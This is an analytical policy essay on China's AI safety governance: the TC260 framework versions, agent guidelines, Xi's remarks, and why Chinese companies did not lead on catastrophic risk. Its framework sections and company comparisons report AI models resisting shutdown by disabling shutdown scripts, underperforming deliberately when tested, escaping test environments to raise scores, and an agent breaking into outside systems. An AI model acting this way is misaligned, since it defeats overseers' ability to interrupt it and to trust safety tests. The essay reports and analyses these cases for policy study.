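In September 2025, TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guide covers three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, leaked or corrupted data, and cyberattacks. The most serious grade includes mass misinformation that threatens national security. TC260 mentioned chatbots that share hacking techniques, but not weapons or loss of control. Still, a company that follows the guide will have a response team, regular drills, a procedure for suspending its service and a contact at the regulator, which would be useful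 in a worse emergency.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and several other countries already had, most of which are government bodies that test advanced models. Singer and colleagues credit some of China's leading AI thinkers with building it. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model.

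Its future role is uncertain. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed that July, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety. A year later, TC260 named that organisation as an authoritative platform for international work on AI governance, which fits the prediction.

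### Three versions of TC260's safety framework

The fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk is in the nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The framework sets out countermeasures for three groups of risks: inherent risks from flaws in the technology, application risks from the way people use it, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European standards project in China, TC260 wrote the framework to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

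The next table draws on the text of version 3.0 and, for the earlier versions, on accounts by Geopolitechs, Reuters (*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026), and Sheehan and Singer (*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | The same scenario, plus a new principle of preventing loss of control | Examples of existing models that resisted shutdown or deceived testers |
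| Self-improvement | Self-copying | A sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence | A self-accelerating trend that has already begun |
| Open models | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to later models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | A category and an appendix |
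| Grading of risks | None | By level of intelligence, type of application and scale | By the same three factors, with measures to match |

Version 1.0 was the first Chinese document of this kind to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. Geopolitechs lists that scenario last among the derivative risks, after job losses, data centres' electricity use and students relying too much on AI. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar whom Chinese state television interviewed in 2026, credits version 2.0 with introducing derivative risks. That seems to be a simplification, since version 1.0 already included the most extreme of them in 2024.

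In version 2.0, TC260 added remedies, saying that people should keep the final decision at critical stages and that systems should have circuit breakers and a "one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch is only useful if the system cannot disable it, and a year later TC260 was describing models that had done so. An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected the new principle to threats to human survival and development.

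In 2024 TC260 had already recognised that AI might give malicious users knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In version 2.0, in 2025, it added missiles and warned that terrorists could learn from systems that look up documents as they answer. It also asked developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that ordinary training gives a model dangerous knowledge.

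The subject reached a central government document in November 2025, when the State Council Information Office called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" in an arms control white paper. The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention AI risks. AI Safety in China suggests that the office may have singled out chemicals because China had recently co-hosted an international workshop on them. The CAC flagged biological risks from AI in September 2026.

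TC260 publishes an official English translation with the framework, so it may be partly intended for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer consider the framework mainly domestic, because the CAC presents it during China's Cybersecurity Week and it leads to Chinese technical standards. This makes it better evidence of what officials think than a speech at the United Nations would be. Companies also contribute to the framework. The acknowledgements of version 2.0 include Alibaba and Huawei, though nothing links either company to the passages on catastrophic risk.

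### What changed in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Two organisations close to the regulator, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Most of the loss-of-control material in the first two versions concerned what a future system might do. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 describes a trend already visible, with models optimising and recursively improving themselves. It asks readers to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured to the Politburo, publicly warned of this in very similar words in July 2025. An English summary published with Thorbecke's column softens the passage to AI that "may show a self-accelerating trend",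 whereas the Chinese text describes the trend as already under way.

A box in version 3.0 covers unexpected autonomous behaviour. Citing industry reports, TC260 describes models that kept working after a shutdown command by changing or disabling the shutdown script. It also describes models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust a safety test. The filing procedure depends on such tests, although they mainly concern content.

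Version 3.0 is also more critical of open models, which are a strength of Chinese industry. TC260 warns that users can remove the safeguards and that no developer can send a fix to every copy. It also criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. According to a state television interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), version 3.0 also lists prohibited uses of downloaded models.

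The general principles of TC260's framework call for research into shared norms on "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险). The same paragraph makes innovation and development the first priority. The framework takes loss of control seriously, but its inherent risks also include countries using export controls to cut off chips and software, which is an argument against American trade policy. Few people outside China would call a chip embargo an AI safety problem, but it fits under *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

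### Grading and agents

TC260 began grading risks in version 2.0, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes. The grades depend on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how many people it reaches, and are meant to guide the choice of measures. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard. Version 3.0 has an appendix of grading principles. Regulators for each industry are meant to adapt the grades to their own field.

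The second factor, intelligence, is the closest these documents come to a rule based on capability. The imaginary laboratory's model, which can find flaws in power station software and guide a novice through making a pathogen, would score high on intelligence but low on scale, since only 200 researchers use it. Its grade would depend on how a regulator combined the factors. The grading system could cover this model, which the Interim Measures do not, if one high score were enough for a high grade, but it might not if the regulator averaged the scores.

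Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, have the longest of the three appendices in version 3.0, at nine pages in Chinese. The main text lists four groups of risks for them:

- an agent may gain or misuse permissions, for example by taking over someone's login;
- it may misunderstand its task or drift away from it while planning;
- an attacker may tamper with the tools it calls;
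- its memory may hold false or stolen information.

Most of these are familiar security problems, but the section on cyberattacks includes a stranger one. TC260 describes an agent pursuing a legitimate goal that breaks a rule, forms an intention to attack by itself, and attacks an outside system without any human attacker. Cyberattacks usually count as misuse by a person, but this one is a form of loss of control. TC260 writes that a severe case could cause a large cyber incident with no warning.

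In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour and to recover from it, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does by itself. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Reuters describes them as a move from principles toward more specific rules. However, guidelines rank below regulations such as the Interim Measures, and "operational" suggests misbehaviour in ordinary business more than a permanent escape from human control.

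Officials have also begun to describe how they would check compliance with version 3.0. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' guardrails. Wang also named contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components as weaknesses.

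### Xi's speech and the American calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He asked the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks. These are two of TC260's three risk categories, so the technical committee's vocabulary had apparently reached him. Xi also said that AI should "always remain under human control", and two months later TC260 put the same requirement into the principles of version 3.0.

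Chinese leaders have sometimes used this phrase in a narrower sense. In 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that people must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In a September 2025 speech to the UN Security Council about autonomous weapons and terrorists, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for AI to stay under human control. In Shanghai, though, Xi was talking about AI in general, and TC260 uses the phrase in a principle about loss of control.

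That September several American AI leaders called for slower development of frontier AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated approach. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as warning of grave risks while also presenting AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, issued a sharp rebuke. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

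TC260 published its warning about self-accelerating AI on the same day. The two statements need not conflict, because Amodei's essay asked China to join a slowdown while casting it as the authoritarian rival, and Beijing could reject both the proposal and its author without denying the risk. Lim thinks Beijing wants an equal part in setting the standards. Still, the rebuke suggests that concern about loss of control has not persuaded the government to slow down, and version 3.0 also puts development first.

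Some of the official concern is about American systems. Reuters reports that on 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that leading American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, pose a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. A security minister would naturally respond to that danger by seeking stronger Chinese defences and perhaps stronger Chinese models, so fear of AI can be a reason to develop it faster.

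Xi met President Trump in Washington on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Before the talks, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. According to Lee, the White House then announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Neither side agreed to slow down. The channel may be useful, since a government that learns of an escaped agent early has more time to contain it.

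Some American specialists doubt that China is sincere about AI guardrails. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), the analyst Melanie Hart said that China had used earlier talks mainly "to gather information about the United States". She said China had often sent diplomats without technical expertise, so sending experts would signal real interest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, rates China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low. Both commented in May, before Xi's Shanghai speech and version 3.0, but neither event resolves Hart's objection, which is about how China behaves in negotiations.

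### Official concern and official priority

Loss of control is now an official concern in China, since both Xi and the CAC's standards committee have raised it under their own names. Its priority is less clear. One speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that leaders had not made up their minds about it.

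CAICT's unusually explicit ranking of November 2025 makes loss of control a medium-to-low priority. CAICT judges each risk by its severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank higher, as a medium priority, because they happen often and involve technology already in use, though they are less serious. AI Safety in China found it surprising that CAICT left out biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

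This method works poorly for catastrophes because a disaster that can happen only once stays low on the list until the technology matures, and by then it may be too late to prepare. CAICT partly allows for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The ranking may also be out of date, because ten months later TC260 was citing models that resisted shutdown. But other work in 2026 kept to CAICT's order of priorities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project from July 2026 as addressing concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

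Political attention grew over this period. In November 2025 about 40 experts, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, wrote a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They warned of risks to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting the deployment of a model found to pose a catastrophic risk. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, but by July 2026 Xi was talking about human control of AI.

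Binding law has moved much less. On 28 October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Under Article 20 the state will support research, data and computing power, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and *anquan* oversight. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion and creates no new duties for developers. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that does bind companies, and it took effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version is softer than the draft overall but protects children more strictly.

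Courts may have more influence on developers of agents than these laws do. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative software is liable only if it was at fault. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary says that developers and providers owe a higher duty of care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard is harsher for AI in robots. The threat of liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts can act only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

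Voluntary guidance can still affect companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into standards and rules much faster than the United States does with similar guidance. The record so far is mixed, and TC260 has usually developed specific requirements for content first. In January 2025 it drew up a plan of standards to carry out version 1.0, and the first ones it completed included rules for labelling AI-generated content. The 2025 filing standard dropped the earlier text's sentence on deception, self-replication and weapons.

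A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, argues that binding rules at least as strong as California's SB 53 would serve Beijing's interests, because a global catastrophe would hurt Chinese people and their rulers too. Such rules would also give American leaders more reason to believe Chinese speeches about safety. The argument is good, but it assumes that Beijing expects rules to reduce the danger without making Chinese companies fall behind American ones.

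### The AI law

A general AI law could close the gap between the frameworks and the binding rules. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. By the end of 2025, a comprehensive law did not seem urgent, though two groups of legal scholars had written model laws. A third group, at Nanjing University, has since proposed a short "basic law" of principles that would leave the details to later regulations.

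The boldest proposal on catastrophic risk comes from Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the first two drafts. In a 2025 essay, Zhou cited scientists' warnings that a superintelligent system could threaten human survival. He wanted the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Such a power could stop a laboratory before its model reached the public. He saw this as a further step after a general law, and acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

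In 2025, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek published an article in *Science* with Zhou, Zhang Linghan and other legal experts. They argued that China's exemptions for research and open-source models help innovation, and suggested consolidating the existing rules, possibly in an AI law. They also recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of possible extreme risks, and asked Chinese developers to give better evidence of their safety measures. The article is a proposal by individuals in a foreign journal, but staff at either company rarely put their names to such a request.

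China seems to have moved faster towards an AI law in 2026. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. In November officials described a planned law on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). They also planned safety standards, partly in response to the possibility of AI escaping human control. The standards would apply from development onwards, whereas Article 2 of the Interim Measures leaves development out. The reports give no date for either the law or the standards.

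## Why the companies did not lead: the explanations compared

By late 2026, China's president, its standards committee and several of its leading scientists had warned about losing control of AI, but no Chinese developer had publicly called for a law to prevent it. Possible explanations involve the companies' weaker models, their need for launch approval, their fear of the state, their founders' aims, and the standing of academics. More than one can be true, but they make different predictions, some of which have failed.

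### Weaker models and scarce chips

Developers may worry most about dangers they have seen in their own labs. In 2023 no Chinese model could do anything very frightening, so an executive in Beijing could assume that any catastrophe would start in California. If this explains the companies' silence, they should have given more warnings as Chinese models improved.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in September 2026 that American developers might perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. He concluded that Chinese companies may need to go faster until they "could also feel the risks", as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’*. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things. Many members of the Chinese public also find doomsday warnings "remote and distinctly Western", according to The Straits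 Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

The next table lists measurements of the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) draws on Stanford University's yearly AI Index. NDTV reports estimates by Britain's AI Security Institute, and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports an estimate by the US government's testing centre. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) covers a joint British and American test that measured only hacking ability.

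| Period | What the testers compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Thirteen months to early 2025 | Performance of Chinese and American models | Fell from 9 to 2 percent | Abiri |
| Most of 2025 | Leading Chinese open models and closed frontier models | 6 to 10 months | NDTV |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek's newest model and leading American models | About 8 months | Axios |
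| 2026 | Leading Chinese open models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| July 2026 | Hacking scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and top American models | 32.2 against 76.2 percent | Shen |

The hacking result gives Xu some support. In the same month, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text answers, so a Chinese model could be close to the frontier in conversation and far behind in a dangerous skill. The joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), includes a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. Three weeks later, Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 because it was so good at that kind of work.

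These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese companies may well have much better systems in private (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). American laboratories also hold models back, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

The American export controls of October 2022 cut Chinese developers off from Nvidia's best processors and made them feel further behind. Nvidia then sold slower versions in China until Washington banned those too, a year later. A company short of computing power has less to spare for safety experiments and little reason to ask its government for another limit. Policy advisers in China often repeat a party saying, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025)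 find that policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as China's view of its technology and economy has changed. By 2026 Beijing was causing part of the shortage itself. In ChinaTalk's discussion that May, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz described Chinese regulators stopping laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted.

This explanation is weak because people elsewhere worried about catastrophic risk long before they had capable models. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in 2011, when no program could hold a conversation. In China, Gao Wen and his co-authors wrote about self-improving AI in 2021, two years before Ernie Bot. The case for catastrophic risk was mostly about future systems, so a lag of 14 months at most was no reason to ignore it.

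The companies were also aware of the argument. Chinese corporate researchers actively follow international debates on AI and bring them into the regulatory process, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, which draws on Sheehan's research.

Chinese executives could also use Xu's version of the argument for as long as American models are a few months ahead, which could be indefinitely. There was already a warning sign to perceive when he spoke, since Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its closed test environment, according to an American security firm that Thorbecke cites. Huawei also sells AI chips, so it stands to gain if Chinese developers speed up.

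### Approval came first

A company that needed the CAC's agreement to launch a chatbot had limited access to officials, so it made sense to use it to discuss the clauses that blocked the launch and leave distant dangers for later.

The recorded objections to the April draft fit this account well, since they dealt with accuracy, data and liability. The pressure continued after the launch. Lee argues that a Chinese developer's most immediate worry is still a content violation that could damage its future business, and that companies find it hard to prioritise catastrophic risk when their political and commercial survival is at stake.

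In the ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan said that Chinese laboratories add little voluntary testing for frontier risks because they face heavy compliance duties, while American laboratories have historically had few duties and put a lot of energy into voluntary tests. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that compliance work caused the difference in testing.

If approval were the main obstacle, companies should have started warning about catastrophic risk after getting it. Most of the companies approved in August 2023 did not, although Zhipu's chief executive signed an international statement seven months later. The approval process could still have deterred the others, because a company must go back to the CAC with its next model, but Zhipu faced the same requirement when its chief executive signed.

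A company that lobbies over compliance can still talk about catastrophic risk. Abiri cites a Reuters report of 25 May 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if its rules were too hard to meet. Five days later, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI, which Altman had signed. Signing it required no lobbying budget, so the need for approval is a good explanation of what Chinese companies lobbied about but not of why their executives said so little about catastrophic risk elsewhere.

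### What executives learned from 2020 to 2022

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted a stock-market listing that would have raised at least $34 billion for Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Over the next year regulators investigated other large internet companies, including DiDi. The campaign eased in 2022, but regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan on 7 July 2023, six days before the CAC published the Interim Measures.

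The usual lesson drawn from the speech is that an executive should not criticise the state in public. Gewirtz thinks the speech has become shorthand for a "regulatory storm" over the whole sector, meant to rein in financial, social and political risks. MERICS similarly concluded that the authorities would not protect a platform's business model if it caused addiction, financial danger or scandal.

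On Gewirtz's reading, an AI executive had even more reason to keep quiet. Politeness protects a company from a regulator who dislikes criticism, but not from one who is looking for sources of systemic risk. An executive who told Beijing that large models might kill millions of people would have given regulators a reason to target his own company in the next campaign. Gewirtz expects such a campaign to reach AI eventually.

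If fear kept executives from leading, we would expect them to speak vaguely in public, stay close to official language and keep frank assessments private. Robin Li's 2023 speeches fit that description. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, but companies also keep test results private for commercial reasons.

A blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu is rare evidence of the limits on what Chinese AI researchers can say publicly. In September 2026, Liu wrote that AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He dropped the subject of communism after one sentence, saying he was worried about the censors. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the post went viral, that state-owned media covered it sympathetically and that DeepSeek did not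 ask Liu to remove it. But the rest of the post attacked Anthropic, which is much safer than criticizing the Chinese government.

Some executives took public positions without visible punishment. A Baidu vice-president criticised the CAC's draft, and Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed two calls for limits on advanced AI, after which his company still listed its shares in Hong Kong. Fear of the state therefore cannot have prevented all public comment. It probably affected how executives phrased their views and may have stopped some from speaking at all, but this is hard to confirm because executives who stay quiet out of fear leave no record of the reason.

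### Scientists had the ear of officials

Because academics have more say than executives in Chinese policy debates, an executive who worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably have left the subject to professors such as Andrew Yao. If this explains why the companies did not lead, most of the warnings would come from professors, and the most outspoken companies would be those with close university ties.

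Zhipu fits. It grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, and its chief executive signed his first warning at a meeting that scientists had organised.

A forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 followed the same pattern. Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had just published essays about the speed of AI progress, and Amodei's essay proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the replies of Gao Wen, Xue Lan and Gong Ke, who lead research institutes rather than companies. The forum took place at a university, though, so the choice of speakers is not surprising.

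The companies could get officials' attention when they wanted it. Tencent and Baidu had both probably influenced the CAC's rules, and DeepSeek's founder was invited to meet Xi in 2025. The scientists' standing therefore does not explain why the companies never raised catastrophic risk with officials. An executive would also have had little to lose by backing Yao in public.

Scientists do not give officials a single message, either. In their 2021 paper, Gao and his co-authors warned that if an AI system improved itself beyond human abilities, the result would by default "inevitably be catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. In Hong Kong, Gao said that "development is paramount". The two positions are compatible, because he would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. But an official who relied on Gao in 2026 would not have heard him argue for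 slowing development.

The standing of academics is much better at explaining how catastrophic risk reached official documents without the companies' help.

### Nobody founded Baidu to prevent a catastrophe

Three of the Western laboratories most vocal about catastrophic risk had founders who thought about it from the start. Legg started DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in London in 2010. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and helped to found OpenAI that December. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff set up Anthropic in 2021 as a company devoted to AI safety. The founders also wanted to build powerful AI, and later to make money from it, but they hired people who shared their worry and had the terms to discuss it.

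Baidu began as a search engine, Alibaba as an online marketplace and Zhipu as a university spin-off. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund. He wanted to pursue general AI and was not motivated by concern about a catastrophe.

If founding aims matter most, companies that were not founded out of concern about catastrophic risk should be quiet about it in every country, however good their models are. Meta is a useful test because it had American freedoms, plenty of chips and a strong model. Its chief AI scientist in 2023, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed fears of extinction. In France, Mistral lobbied against rules on powerful models. Neither the CAC nor Jack Ma's experience can explain either case.

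The surrounding community also matters. Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that frontier safety research has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China. Zhang traces much of the American earnestness about AI to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason to find how to do the most good. At a conference in Seoul in 2026, Zhang explained Amodei's politics to a Chinese acquaintance who had worked around AI for years. The acquaintance found it hard to believe that a chief executive would act on anything so simple.

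In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people at most tasks but have not accepted that it may go far beyond them. Someone with that view would worry more about jobs and hackers than about extinction.

Founding aims explain only part of the difference. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the extinction statement, although Microsoft was not founded to make AI safe. Zhang Peng, whose company was not founded for that purpose either, later called for a ban on superintelligence. The explanation also leaves open why nobody in China started a company like Anthropic. Fear of the state may be part of the reason. The position of academics may be another, since a Chinese scientist with Amodei's worries could stay at Tsinghua and advise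 the government.

### What happened as the gap closed

Chinese models came much closer to the frontier after 2024, which allows a rough test.

| Explanation | What it predicts after 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | More warnings as models improve | More warnings about agents and hacking, but no request for a law |
| Need for approval | More warnings once filing becomes routine | Approved services passed 1,200, and most of the companies stayed quiet |
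| Fear of the state | Companies speak after officials do, in similar terms | Mostly so, though Zhang Peng signed his first warning before the party's July 2024 decision on AI oversight |
| Academics' standing | Professors remain the main voices | They did |
| Founding aims | Little change in existing companies | Some change at Zhipu, ByteDance and DeepSeek |

Companies did begin to speak about risks, mainly those of their own products. Zhipu's warning about GLM-5.3 is the clearest example. Thorbecke reports that Liang put his name to a DeepSeek paper that calls the behaviour of AI agents potentially "untrustworthy".

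Other statements went the opposite way. In July 2026 Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models (Popa 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*), so Tang's argument also defended his company's business. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Amodei thought self-improving AI was the development that most needed a speed limit.

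Outsiders may miss some of what Chinese companies say about catastrophic risk. Qian agreed with Xu that American laboratories see more danger, and has also argued that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms.

As the gap narrowed, Chinese executives spoke more candidly about risk but did not campaign for regulation. Their candour may also have had other causes. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of its Mythos model, and in July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Chinese executives would have noticed both events however good their own models were.

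The state's position was changing at the same time. TC260 described loss of control in September 2024, three months before 17 companies promised to research frontier safety. ByteDance's model unit created its department for catastrophic risks three months after Xi's speech in Shanghai. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication. No large Chinese developer had issued so strong a warning in its own name. This sequence suggests that official approval mattered at least as much as capability, although companies may also have been reacting to the same news as officials.

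### Britain, the United States, the European Union and China in 2023

If having strong AI companies makes a government worry about catastrophic risk, China's government should have worried early. Three other governments also had to decide what to do about advanced AI in 2023.

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the statement issued afterwards mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced the summit that was later held at Bletchley Park. Britain focused it on severe frontier risks and invited China despite strong objections, as Singer and colleagues recount. Sunak also had sources outside the laboratories, such as Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned about superhuman AI in the Financial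 Times that April and took charge of the government's AI taskforce in June. By the end of the year Britain had a safety institute that tested models, but no law required companies to submit to tests.

On 16 May, Altman asked a US Senate committee to license the most capable models. On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House voluntary commitments to test their models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. Amodei testified to the Senate four days later. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of dangerous models includes those that could evade human control through deception. The order also covers bias, privacy, jobs and fraud, so catastrophic risk was one reason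 for it among several.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on such models with codes of conduct. Mistral, based in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, had lobbied for lighter rules, arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

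The negotiators kept binding rules anyway in their December 2023 deal. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble lists loss of control and help with weapons among the risks, alongside discrimination and threats to democracy.

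| Place | Capable developers at home | Did they warn their government of catastrophe? | Did catastrophic risk shape government action in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, in a summit and an institute |
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Some did | Partly, in commitments and reporting duties |
| European Union | Mistral and Aleph Alpha, both behind the frontier | No, and they opposed rules on models | Partly, in a binding law |
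| China | Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu and others | Not publicly | Only abroad, in the Bletchley Declaration |

China shows that having capable domestic developers is not enough to make a country frame AI in terms of catastrophic risk. Chinese companies were closer to the frontier than European ones, yet China's binding 2023 rules dealt with content. The explanation that countries adopt this framing when developers warn of the risk and are listened to fits Britain and the United States much better.

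The European Union is the hard case to explain, because it passed the strictest law even though its local developers resisted. Parliament, scientists and civil society groups could press for rules without the developers' support, and the EU's negotiators had also heard from American laboratories. Resistance within the EU came partly from the two countries with leading developers, though Italy, which had none, also resisted.

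Whether a government listens to companies' warnings also depends on who is in office. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, while the same California laboratories were still giving warnings. Gewirtz recalls that senior officials openly mocked AI safety and took it more seriously only after Mythos, a model that could break into computers. Years of speeches had not persuaded them, which is a reason to doubt that a few speeches from Baidu would have changed the Interim Measures.

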